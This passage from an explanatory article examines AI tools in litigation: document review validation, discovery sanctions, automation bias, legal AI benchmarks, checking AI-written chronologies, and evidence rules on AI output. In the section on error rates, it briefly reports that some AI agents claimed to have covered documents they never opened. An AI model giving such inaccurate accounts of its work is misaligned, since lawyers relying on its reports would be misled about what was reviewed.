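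*The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes that ruling and recommends putting one senior lawyer who knows the case in charge of the review. This lawyer would draft the instructions, study the model's mistakes and approve the validation results. This makes one informed person answerable for the whole review. But somebody else should judge the sample, or an overly narrow definition could go unnoticed.

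### Professional duties under Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators can discipline a lawyer who breaks the state's version of the rules.

To be competent, a lawyer must reasonably understand the benefits and risks of the tool or get help from someone who does. The lawyer must also check the output to "an appropriate degree", which depends on the tool and the task. In an ABA example close to document review, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding its summaries accurate. This supports checking a sample, but the sample has to resemble the documents in the case.

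Under the duty of confidentiality, a lawyer must get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what its users type. A general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The duty of supervision requires partners to set a policy on AI, train their staff and vet outside providers. If a vendor's technician sets the cut-off in the pump case, the supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that the technician's work meets the lawyers' own professional duties.

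Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spend, even if the work would have taken longer without AI. A lawyer who spent 18 hours on a model's instructions, as in the Redgrave study, could bill a client for that time, but generally not for time spent learning the software. If the client has agreed, the firm can pass on a vendor's per-document charge at cost. A subscription the firm uses for all its work is more likely to count as overhead, which the firm normally has to cover itself.

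Later guidance has mostly applied the same duties to newer tools. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) covers AI agents as well as chatbots, creates no new duties and holds lawyers fully responsible for work done with AI. An agent is harder to supervise than a fixed instruction because it chooses its own searches. A lawyer would need a log of those searches to know what it had looked for.

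### When a production falls short

Courts have long criticised lawyers who leave the search to the client. In *Herman v. City of New York* (2020), a federal court in New York found it inappropriate for a lawyer to assume that a client's own collection is complete without checking for significant gaps. According to Berman, the *Grullon* court cited this decision.

Relying on a vendor carries a similar risk. In *Ellsworth v. CVS Health* (2024), a whistleblower case in Pennsylvania, CVS audited its discovery vendor's work and found that about 47,000 documents had not received the review they should have, partly because of typing errors in the search terms. The law firm Sidley reports that the court refused to make CVS start again, because discovery requires a diligent search, not a perfect one. But CVS had to give sworn declarations describing its process and the errors the audit had found.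 The signing lawyer could have caught the typing errors earlier by reading the search terms and checking how many documents each returned.

*BCBSM v. Walgreen* led to a sanction over a review that used TAR, though not a language model. Health insurers accused the pharmacy chain Walgreens of fraudulent pricing and used continuous active learning (CAL) to search their own documents. According to *Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee-Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies* (Boehning and Toal, 2026), the insurers hired a vendor, trained the software and applied it to nearly three million documents. In August 2022, after producing fewer than 18,000 documents, they told the court that their production was "substantially complete" and that they had taken "exceptional care".

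Walgreens knew that some of the same insurers had produced about 140,000 documents in a related case against CVS. It found documents from that case that were missing from this one, and the insurers admitted that their software had scored them below the cut-off. The insurers then produced more than 280,000 further documents by March 2023.

The court appointed Maura Grossman as special master to investigate. She had the insurers complete a diagnostic protocol and, according to eDiscovery Today's *Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol Devised by Special Master to Assess Plaintiff Productions* (2023), planned to do the calculations herself. She found a "huge discrepancy" between the number of responsive documents the insurers had expected and the number they produced. Walgreens then labelled samples using the insurers' original definition of responsiveness, and the insurers retrained their software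 on those labels. The retrained software then found another 77,003 responsive documents. The insurers had called their production substantially complete when it contained less than 5% of the documents they eventually handed over.

In a September 2025 ruling quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions* (2026), Judge Virginia Kendall faulted the insurers for narrowing their definition of responsiveness partway through, making "simple math errors" and never manually reviewing more than 500,000 documents that they had left out of the TAR process. A signing lawyer could have found all of these faults without understanding how the classifier worked. Comparing the expected number of documents with the actual number would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

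In January 2026 the court ordered the insurers and their lawyers to pay $370,561.60 in legal fees and $22,230 towards the special master's costs (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *BCBSM, Inc. v. Walgreen Co*, 2026). Walgreens recovered about 9% of the almost $4.5 million it had asked for. Kendall made the award under Rule 37, which normally makes the loser of a motion to compel pay for that motion. She refused further sanctions, which Walgreens had sought partly under Rule 26(g). Walgreens therefore had to bear most of what it spent on repairing the insurers' review, which makes the award a weak deterrent. In July 2026 Walgreens asked for new sanctions over emails that it says one of the insurers and its subsidiary failed to produce (Wood, *Late Emails Undercut BCBS Pricing Suit, Walgreens Says*, 2026).

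### How an AI's answer affects the person checking it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without properly checking it. It does the most harm when people accept a wrong answer to a question they would have got right alone. Suppose the model marks the pump engineer's email as not responsive, with the explanation that it "discusses material properties, not a product failure". A tired reviewer may be convinced by the explanation, even if they would have marked the email responsive without it.

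Adding a second reviewer may not help if both reviewers see the model's answer, because their agreement may show only that it influenced them in the same way. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people working alone made fairly random errors, while people correcting a machine's labels made more systematic ones.

The Redgrave study gives the best-known example from document review, but its meaning is disputed. After judging the benchmark sample blind, Reiss re-examined 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and aiR had marked responsive. This time he could see aiR's reasons and citations. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline, and left the other 135 unchanged.

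Keeling, who led the study, sees these ten changes as corrections. He says aiR drew the expert's attention to documents he had misjudged, and that the expert did not simply defer to it, since he usually stood by his first decision. Cameron objects that aiR's reasons may have been convincing but wrong, because no second expert checked the changed labels. Cameron also says the study observed automation bias in real conditions, but that claims too much, because without an independent check of the labels nobody can tell whether the changes were mistakes.

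Reiss might have changed a few decisions just from rereading the documents, regardless of aiR's reasons. The archivist mentioned earlier judged the same documents differently on two occasions.

Cameron proposes repeating the exercise in both directions, with an independent expert to judge the result. A control group would deal with the effect of rereading:

1. Collect documents on which the first expert and the tool disagree, including those that the expert accepted and the tool rejected.
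2. Have the expert reread them all, with the tool's reasons shown for a random half.
3. Have independent experts label every document without seeing any earlier answer.
4. Compare the changes in the two halves with the independent labels.

The reasons corrected mistakes, rather than merely persuading the expert, if they moved the expert towards the independent experts' labels more often than away from them. The test would need a larger sample than Redgrave's, in which aiR rejected only nine of the documents that Reiss accepted.

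Until someone runs it, reviewers can do what Reiss did and record a blind decision before reading the tool's reasons. The lawyers should keep both decisions and use the blind ones to measure recall.

### Experiments on checking AI output

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from the closest legal experiment. In it, 66 law students checked whether debt collection cases met legal requirements, such as proof of who owned the debt. A language model recommended an answer for each requirement and highlighted the supporting passages in the court file. Students with this help were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. They gained most on requirements that meant searching many pages.

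The researchers built the tool they tested, and the students had more time than court staff, who spend about four minutes on a case. The questions were also more concrete than the question of whether an email is responsive. But the design is useful for document review. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's free-form explanations made people rely on it too much, and others in which checkable evidence reduced this overreliance. A reviewer using aiR should therefore read the cited passage in the document itself before reading the rationale. Citations don't reveal relevant passages that the model overlooked, so reviewers checking the set-aside documents still have to read them in full.

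Worledge and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment with 206 law students who read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment outside law, in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When the workers had to type in the right figure to correct an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong answers. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) report in the published version that a bonus for good performance made no meaningful difference.

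Experts may be less prone to automation bias than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies of experts doing realistic tasks tended to show little or none. Contract reviewers probably fall in between, because they have legal training but often know little about the case and have thousands of documents to get through.

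Reviewers will probably overrule the model less often if the review screen lets them accept its label with one click but makes them write a reason to reject it. To test the reviewers, the lawyers could mix in 40 documents with deliberately wrong labels. If the reviewers catch only 20 of them, their approval of the other documents' labels is weak evidence that those labels are correct.

### A file note for one review

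The signing lawyer may have to explain the review years later, to prosecutors as well as to the other side. Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026), in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden*, report that American prosecutors often demand details of a company's technology-assisted review (TAR) protocols and question its AI methods closely. The law firm Quinn Emanuel recommends a memorandum recording the tool's version and settings, every draft of the instructions, the validation results, the supervising lawyers, and any files left out of the AI review.

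For the pump maker, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| Decision or check | Who | What the note records | Would a judge ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Associate A and the client's IT manager | 12 mailboxes and one shared drive; 200,000 documents after removing duplicates; no search terms | Yes, especially if a source seems to be missing |
| Definition of responsive | Partner | Any softening, leak or failure of Model 40 seals, including customer complaints; no change after 3 March | Yes, because a later narrowing can hide documents |
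| Tool | Vendor's project manager | Name, version and settings; borderline documents count as relevant | Probably |
| Instructions | Associate A | Six drafts with test results; the sixth run on the whole collection | Perhaps, but the company may claim work-product protection |
| Files the model could not process | Vendor's project manager | 2,600 photographs, long reports and errors; people read them all | Yes |
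| Human review | Contract reviewers | Read 11,600 documents: the 9,000 the model marked and the 2,600 it could not process; accepted 3,800 | Yes, if the sample shows many wrong rejections |
| Expected number | Partner | 21 responsive documents in an early random sample of 1,000, suggesting about 4,200 in all | Yes, if the production is much smaller |
| Blind sample | Associate B, who saw no earlier labels | Responsive: 475 of 500 accepted, 10 of 500 rejected by people, 5 of 2,000 set aside by the model; estimated recall 85% | Yes, probably first |
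| Follow-up | Partner | Three of the five set-aside documents were German test reports; people read all 1,100 German documents in that pile and found 260 more to produce | Yes |
| Certification | Partner | Read the sample results and all 15 missed documents before signing | Only if someone challenges the signature |

The note should also give the uncertainty in the 85% recall estimate. Because the set-aside sample contained only five responsive documents, recall could plausibly be between about 74% and 92%, before allowing for error in the other two samples. The 260 German documents found afterwards don't raise the estimate.

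The partner's views on the strength of the case belong in a separate document. The court in *Ellsworth* ordered CVS to give a detailed account of its process but let it leave out its lawyers' opinions and legal theories. If the note is purely factual, the pump maker could answer a similar order within days, without first arguing over which sentences to redact.

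## Using AI to summarise and interpret the documents found

The factory owner's lawyers now have nearly 4,000 of the pump maker's documents and must work out what happened. A language model can summarise a long test report, put events in date order, list the people involved, answer questions across the collection or draft an outline for the manager's deposition. *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, a forecast by the law firm Winston & Strawn, predicted that such uses would be routine by the end of 2026 and called them "arguably lower-risk" because they don't involve deciding which documents to produce. The risk is lower for the pump maker, because it hands over the same documents either way. But the factory owner's lawyers can still damage their client's case if they question the manager using a mistaken chronology.

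### Why a chronology has no answer key

A responsiveness label records one judgement about one document, so lawyers can compare it with another person's label and count the matches. A chronology involves many choices about which events to include and how to describe them. If the dispute is about whether the factory owner sued in time, the chronology should probably start with the first leak the owner noticed. If it is about what the pump maker concealed, it should probably start with the first internal warning. Two good lawyers could write equally acceptable chronologies that share only half their entries.

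Cameron's *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* argues that recall and precision can't validate interpretive work. These measures show whether the production included the right documents, but not whether a summary was faithful or whether the tool identified the important witnesses. Cameron adds that the Redgrave study tested no summaries or chronologies, although the same software licence lets lawyers generate them. He doesn't think citations solve the problem. As Maura Grossman has pointed out, a citation shows that the tool looked at the right document, but not that it interpreted the document correctly.

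Legal IT Insider's *From TAR TO HAR Report*, which Cameron wrote in March 2026, predicts that relying only on the existing TAR framework for generative AI will probably lead to a major discovery failure and sanctions.

A review with excellent recall can still feed a chronology full of mistakes, as Cameron says. But there is some solid evidence behind interpretive work, although he writes that there is none. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI published scores for AI tools and lawyers on ten chronologies, based on 118 dates and facts that law firms had said a good answer needed. Harvey Assistant and the lawyers, who worked without AI, both scored 80.2%, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel scored 78%. On summaries, CoCounsel scored 77.2% and the lawyers 50.3%, partly because the lawyers wrote less.

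Those scores are now out of date, and they somewhat overstated the tools' performance because vendors could withdraw from a task before publication. Each chronology also came from a single document, which is much easier than building one from 4,000 documents. Vals AI acknowledged that the right level of detail may depend on the lawyer's preference or purpose. But the study showed that lawyers can score parts of a chronology even if they can't agree on a perfect one.

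### How summaries and answers go wrong

An invented fact is hard to notice when most of the sentence is true. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a summary that valued a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited testimony mentioned $10 million but not life insurance. A lawyer who opened the citation and saw the figure might well have accepted the whole claim. Invented quotations are easier to catch because software can automatically match them against the source text, as aiR does.

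A tool can also attribute words to the wrong person. In a deposition, the factory owner's lawyer might ask the manager, "You knew about the seals in March, didn't you?" and the manager might answer, "I don't remember." A summary stating that the manager knew in March would present the lawyer's accusation as the manager's testimony.

Errors in small words can matter as much as errors in names. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists types of error in summaries of financial texts, including dropping a "not", turning a tentative statement into a definite one and merging separate claims. If the engineer wrote that the seals "may soften in some conditions", summarising this as "the seals soften" makes the company look more certain than it was.

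Some mistakes reverse the reported outcome of a case. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) describes a case in which South Korea's Supreme Court rejected an appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. The language model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary that had the Supreme Court agreeing with the appeal court. The summary looked plausible because it used concepts that do come up in such disputes.

A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the manager testifies in the morning that he read the engineer's email in March, then corrects the date to August after lunch. If the summary includes only the morning's answer, checking the citation for that answer will not reveal the correction.

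The same can happen when a tool answers a question from a few retrieved passages. Vals AI asked AI tools and human lawyers how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, at a 2017 deposition. Page 2 of the transcript listed three lawyers for her and two for the company. On page 14, the company's two lawyers said they also represented her as chief executive, which made five. Vincent AI found the later passage, but Harvey Assistant and the human lawyers did not.

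If the search finds nothing about an event, the model may take that as evidence that the event didn't happen. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text didn't discuss fundraising, and the model answered that the company "did not raise any funds". In the pump case, the model could make the same mistake by stating that nobody warned the customers, when the search had missed the warning.

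### How often current models make these mistakes

Recent models get most points right but seldom complete a long piece of legal work without an error or omission. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, publishes a benchmark in which an AI agent reads a file of documents and writes something a lawyer might need, such as a report. Experts set the criteria for each task by listing the facts, conclusions and citations the answer requires. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results for 44 models on 120 private tasks. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 27.1% of the tasks.

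Small error rates add up over a long document. If each of 35 independent points has a 96.3% chance of being right, the chance that all 35 are right is 0.963³⁵, or about 27%. A long chronology is therefore likely to contain mistakes even if the tool is very accurate on each entry.

The models are improving quickly. In May 2026, the best result that *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported for Harvey was 7.1%, by Claude Opus 4.7. This result is only loosely comparable with November's, because Harvey and Vals AI have since corrected some tasks and changed the testing software.

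Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee that the rest of the document is true. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore also checks each answer against the source documents for hallucinations, and counts one as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. These are four of its results, each at the model's highest setting:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks completed in full with no material hallucination |
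|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark met the most criteria of the four models but also produced the most material hallucinations, more than 50 times as many as Astra for Law. A buyer who looked only at the first column would choose Muse Spark without seeing that risk. Both benchmarks cover many kinds of legal work besides litigation and use language models as judges, so they are only a rough guide to how a tool would handle the pump maker's files.

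Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, ran a test closer to discovery, using 400 questions about emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. For each question, software retrieved five emails and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered from them. The model got 92.8% of the questions right, but only 80% of the 45 that required combining several pieces of information, as a lawyer building a chronology would often need to do.

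Chen and colleagues also reworded the questions and examined 355 failures across all the versions. In 237 of them, the right email was not among the five given to the model. The model reported that the information was missing in only 23% of those cases and answered confidently in 74%. The other 118 answers were marked wrong even though the model had the right email. Of these, 21 had been marked incorrectly. Among the remaining 97, 54 contained unsupported statements and 24 came from one of the other emails. These results support Grossman's point about citations.

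The wording of a question can make the search worse. When researchers added chatty background to the question, accuracy fell by 26 points with an older keyword-based search method but by only 3 with a newer one. Short, direct questions are safer for lawyers who don't know which method their tool uses.

Leaving events out seems to be a bigger problem than putting them in the wrong order. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the facts of Chinese court cases. GPT-5.4 put four listed events in the right order 98.4% of the time. When it had to find the nearest event to a given one, or every event between two others, it was right 84.7% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, scored 98.2% and 88.7% on the same tasks. Events in court judgments usually appear in a fairly clear order, so a company's emails would probably be harder.

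*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) found similar gaps in 12,510 runs on Harvey's benchmark. Failures to recall facts and figures from long files were among the largest and fastest-growing groups of errors. Some agents also reported covering documents they had never opened. A lawyer can catch this by comparing the agent's log of opened files with the list of files it was given.

An error rate depends on what the checkers count as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes written by three AI products. The share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A vendor's claim that its summaries are 95% accurate means little unless the vendor shows how it defined an error.

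### What lawyers can check

Much of a chronology can be checked with yes-or-no questions. A checker splits each entry into separate claims about the date, the person and the event, and marks whether the cited source supports each one. The chronology's precision is the share of claims that are supported. The checker should read the source before the entry, to limit automation bias, and should work from a list of error types. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reading AI answers to scholarly questions rarely noticed invented citation details without help, and one did so only because the mistake was in the expert's own name. The experts identified more of the invented details when they had a list of error types.

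Checking claims against their sources can't reveal what the chronology left out. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that looks for omissions in deposition summaries. A language model lists the facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer then decides which missing facts matter. If the model leaves a fact off the list, the lawyer won't see that the summary omits it. The prototype uses nine real depositions, but the researchers don't report testing whether it helps lawyers catch more errors.

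Lawyers can also test a tool with facts they already know. They might add 20 invented emails about the seals to a copy of the collection and see how many the tool includes. If it includes 18, the estimated inclusion rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. Invented emails may be easier to find than real ones, because their authors tend to state the point clearly. Real documents that a lawyer has already identified as important make a better test, and using them avoids the risk of a fake email ending up in the working files.

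A third method is to produce the chronology twice, independently. Cameron complains that the same prompt can give materially different results an hour later, but lawyers can use the differences to decide where to look. Suppose one run lists 40 genuine events and the other lists 36, with 30 in common. The second run found 30 of the first run's 40 events, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the relevant events, there are about 48 in total (36 ÷ 0.75). The two runs together found 46, so about two are missing from both.

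That estimate is probably too low, because two runs of the same model tend to miss the same things. If neither run links "the blue unit" to the pump, both could omit every email that uses that name and still agree. The comparison is more useful if the second run uses a different model and instructions from a different lawyer.

These methods answer a good part of Cameron's objection, because they test whether the entries are true and whether important events are missing. A lawyer who knows the case still has to judge whether the chronology gives the right events the most weight, as they would if a junior colleague had written it. Checking also has to lead to corrections. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked their drafts and then revised them completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks, which is a lot when the best model completed only 7.1%. This was a correlation, so better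 agents may simply have checked more often.

### Checking a five-entry chronology

Suppose the factory owner's lawyers ask a tool what the pump maker knew about the seals and when. It returns five entries, and a lawyer checks each one against the documents it cites.

| Entry | What the cited documents contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023: an engineer tells a manager that the seals soften above 80 degrees | An email with that date, sender, recipient and statement | Keep |
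| 16 March: the manager agrees to leave the problem out of the customer notice | A reply reading "Agreed, leave it out of the customer notice" | Keep, but also cite the engineer's message, which shows what "it" was |
| 20 April: the company sends customers a notice that does not mention temperature | A four-page notice about maintenance, with nothing on temperature | Keep |
| 4 May: laboratory tests prove that the seals fail at 80 degrees | A German report dated 05.04.2023, in which two of twelve seals softened and the laboratory asked for more tests | Change the date to 5 April and describe the result accurately |
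| 12 June: the company replaces the leaking pumps in Phoenix | One email reporting leaks in Phoenix and another about replacement pumps for Tulsa | Split into two entries |

All five entries cite real documents on the right subject, so someone who only opened the links would have approved them all. The date error matters most. In German dates, the day comes before the month, so the company had the test results 15 days before it sent the notice, not 14 days after. The correct date helps the factory owner, and the accurate description of the tests helps the pump maker.

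The lawyer then looks for what the tool left out. She searches for "the blue unit", reads the manager's emails from the gaps in the chronology, and asks the opposite question: what did the company do to fix the seals? She also reads a random sample of documents that the chronology didn't cite.

She finds two more events. On 9 January a customer complained about water on a boiler-room floor, and someone forwarded the complaint to the manager. The company may therefore have known of a problem two months before the engineer's email. On 27 March the manager stopped shipments of "the blue unit" to hot regions until new seals arrived. The pump maker can use the halt to show that it acted responsibly, but the factory owner can ask why it told existing customers nothing. Without the second search, the lawyer might first have heard of the halt in shipments from the manager during the deposition.

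Checking five entries this way might take an hour or two, but a real chronology may have 200. The lawyer should check every entry she plans to put to a witness or cite to the court, and can check a random sample of the rest. If she checks 50 of 200 entries and finds no mistakes, as many as ten of the 200 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. She should therefore check any remaining entry against its source if it becomes important.

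## Offering AI analysis of documents as evidence at trial

The factory owner's lawyers can use an AI-written chronology to prepare their case without showing it to the court. But if they want the jury to rely on something AI produced, the judge must first decide whether the rules of evidence allow it.

Judges treat a document that AI found like any other document, because the jurors can read it for themselves. To use the engineer's email about the softening seals, the factory owner must show that it is relevant and genuine, which is easy when the pump maker produced it from its own server. The email is not hearsay (an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true), because the federal rules exempt an employee's statement about their work when the other side offers it against the employer.

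If a lawyer offered an AI tool's analysis of documents as evidence, the jurors would have to trust the tool. For example, if the tool counted 900 warnings to the company about its seals, the jurors could not find that total in any one email. A search also becomes analysis when a lawyer offers its result as proof. If the pump maker's lawyer tells the jury that a search of 200,000 documents found no internal warning about heat, the value of that result depends on how many documents the search missed.

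### The dispute over applying the expert test to searches

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* test, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision.

In *Da Silva Moore*, the 2012 case in which Judge Peck approved technology-assisted review (TAR), the plaintiffs argued that he had to apply the Rule 702 test for expert evidence to the software. Peck held that Rule 702 does not govern how a party searches for documents in discovery. Nobody was offering the emails at trial as the result of a scientific process, and each email's admissibility would depend on the email itself. Peck added that the test would apply if a party wanted an expert to present the search results at trial.

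David Waxse, then a federal magistrate judge in Kansas, and Brenda Yoakum-Kriz took the opposite view in a 2013 law review article, arguing that Rule 702 should apply to experts on computer-assisted review even in discovery disputes. Without a test of this kind, a judge may decide a technical question based only on what the lawyers say. The court in *Jeffries*, for example, accepted without expert evidence that nobody could retrieve a document from a model trained on it.

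Judges have generally followed Peck, and his approach is the better default. A search has to be reasonable, not scientifically proven, and a full hearing on every tool could cost more than the review. Judges also learn more from a blind sample of the results than from an argument about the method. Waxse's position is stronger when the dispute depends on a technical fact that no sample can settle. The judge can then ask for a sworn explanation from an expert and question that expert on Rule 702's criteria without holding a full *Daubert* hearing.

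### A chart drawn from 40,000 emails

Suppose the pump maker had produced 40,000 emails. A paralegal at the factory owner's law firm has a language model label every email that reports a seal problem and draw a chart for 2023. The lawyers want her to present the chart to the jury. She wrote the instruction and printed the result, but she has not read the emails and can't explain how the model labelled them.

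| What the chart shows | How the software produced it |
|---|---|
| The number of emails sent each month | Counted the dates in the metadata |
| 900 emails reporting a seal problem, by month | The model read and labelled each email |
| "Management awareness" rising from 2 to 8 out of 10 by April | The model inferred what the managers knew |

The lawyers would probably start with Rule 1006, which lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The records must themselves be admissible, and the other side must be able to inspect them. The pump maker already has these emails, and most are admissible as its employees' statements. A forwarded customer complaint is harder to use. It is hearsay if the factory owner offers it to prove that a seal leaked, but not if the owner offers it only to show that the pump maker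 had heard about a leak.

The monthly totals should cause no difficulty, because anyone can recount them. For the 900 labels, the lawyers need a witness who can say they are right. Suppose the paralegal reads all 900 emails and agrees with the model on 810. She also reads a random 1,500 of the other 39,100 and finds three that report a problem. This suggests the model missed about 78 such emails, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 228. At the pace of the contract reviewers in the Redgrave study, her checking would take about 77 hours, while reading all 40,000 would take about 1,300.

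She could then testify that at least 810 emails report a seal problem and defend each of them under cross-examination. She could not safely say that nobody reported a problem before March, because a single missed email could prove her wrong. The trend is also uncertain. If employees mostly wrote "the blue unit" until April and the model missed emails that used that nickname, the chart might show warnings rising when they had not.

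The chart also covers only the emails the pump maker handed over. If the company's review missed the emails from one month, the chart would show none for that month, even though employees had written some. The lawyers should label it as a summary of the emails produced, not of everything the company's employees wrote.

The lawyers can't offer the awareness score as a summary under Rule 1006, because it doesn't report the content of any email.

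The lawyers might instead call the chart an illustrative aid under Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024. A lawyer may show jurors an aid that helps them understand the evidence or an argument, unless the risk of misleading them, or a similar danger, substantially outweighs its usefulness. The aid is not evidence, and jurors normally can't take it with them when they deliberate. If 30 of the emails were already in evidence, an AI-drawn timeline of them would make a good aid, because the jurors could check it against the emails. A chart based on thousands of emails that are not in evidence would give jurors new information, so the lawyers can't avoid Rule 1006 by calling it an illustrative aid.

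### The chart as expert evidence

An expert could also rely on the chart. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 applies to AI that a testifying expert uses to reach a conclusion. The expert would have to defend the method under cross-examination and, after the order in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, should expect to hand over the prompts. Relying on AI can also damage an expert at trial. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which the expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

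The paralegal is a lay witness, so she can describe what she did but can't give an opinion that depends on specialised knowledge. If she testifies only that the tool produced the chart, no rule directly requires the judge to test whether the tool was reliable. Furman's report describes the same gap for facial recognition, when the witness merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

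The lawyers might not need her as a witness, because Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate to authenticate the output of a computer system. But authentication shows only that the chart is what the lawyers say it is, such as the output of a named tool on a particular date, not that it is right.

Andrea Roth, a law professor who has worked with the committee on the problem, told it at its May 2026 meeting that a judge can currently admit a tool's analytical conclusions through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny. At the same meeting, the Justice Department said judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how the parties present evidence. A careful judge could demand an expert for the chart or exclude it as misleading, but another might admit it and let the jurors decide how far to trust it.

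### The 2025 draft of Rule 707

The committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. In May 2025 it voted 8–1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish a draft for comment, according to the law firm Proskauer. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the party would have to show that the output rested on sufficient facts or data and came from reliable methods, reliably applied. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

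Of the 59 written comments received by the 16 February 2026 deadline, three supported the draft rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The law firm Steptoe thought the rule could help white-collar defendants who wanted to offer an AI-driven forensic accounting report, since they would know what they had to prove.

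Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. Others wanted a separate standard for machines. One critic, in testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), objected to making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee answered that a separate standard would subject an expert who used AI to two different tests.

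Some opponents feared that the rule would let parties offer AI output without an expert. *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence. I find this only partly convincing, because the paralegal can already try to offer her chart without an expert under the current rules, and she would have less to prove. But an explicit rule might lead more lawyers to try it.

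The commenters also disagreed about whether the problem had appeared in court. The Justice Department said it had not yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already happening, especially in criminal cases.

The draft has a different weakness when applied to the chart, because it covers only evidence that would need an expert if a human witness gave it. A person who had read all 40,000 emails could say how many reported a seal problem without being an expert. The 900 labels would therefore probably fall outside the rule, even though nobody had read the emails and the model could be wrong. The committee was thinking of tasks that require expertise when people do them. Its example, according to Proskauer, was an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The emails require only ordinary reading, and the model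 is used because nobody wants to pay people to read so many.

A judge might still apply the rule, reasoning that only an expert could vouch for a language model's labels. But the draft compares the tool's conclusion with what a human witness might say, and the conclusion here is a count of emails. The rule would apply more clearly if the tool used word choice to estimate which employee had written an unsigned warning, because courts would expect a linguist to give that opinion.

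The awareness score should fail either way. Jurors can read the emails the managers received and decide for themselves what the managers knew, so a number from a model or an expert would add little except an appearance of precision.

The rule would extend to AI-assisted discovery tools, as Proskauer writes, but only if a party offers the tools' output as evidence. It would not apply if a party only used such a tool to find the engineer's email.

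### The revised draft

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the published draft and compared three revised versions. The first would always require an expert to show the judge that the AI was reliable. The second would also require an expert to testify before the jury, so that the other side could cross-examine them. The members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires an expert to establish reliability but lets the judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, "in exceptional circumstances".

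The preferred version writes the four requirements of Rule 702 into Rule 707 instead of referring to them. It also makes three other changes:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence", and drops the exemption for simple instruments.
- It makes the evidence inadmissible unless the party offering it gives the other side reasonable notice and a fair chance to respond.
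- It exempts facts that a court may accept without proof, such as a distance measured with Google Maps.

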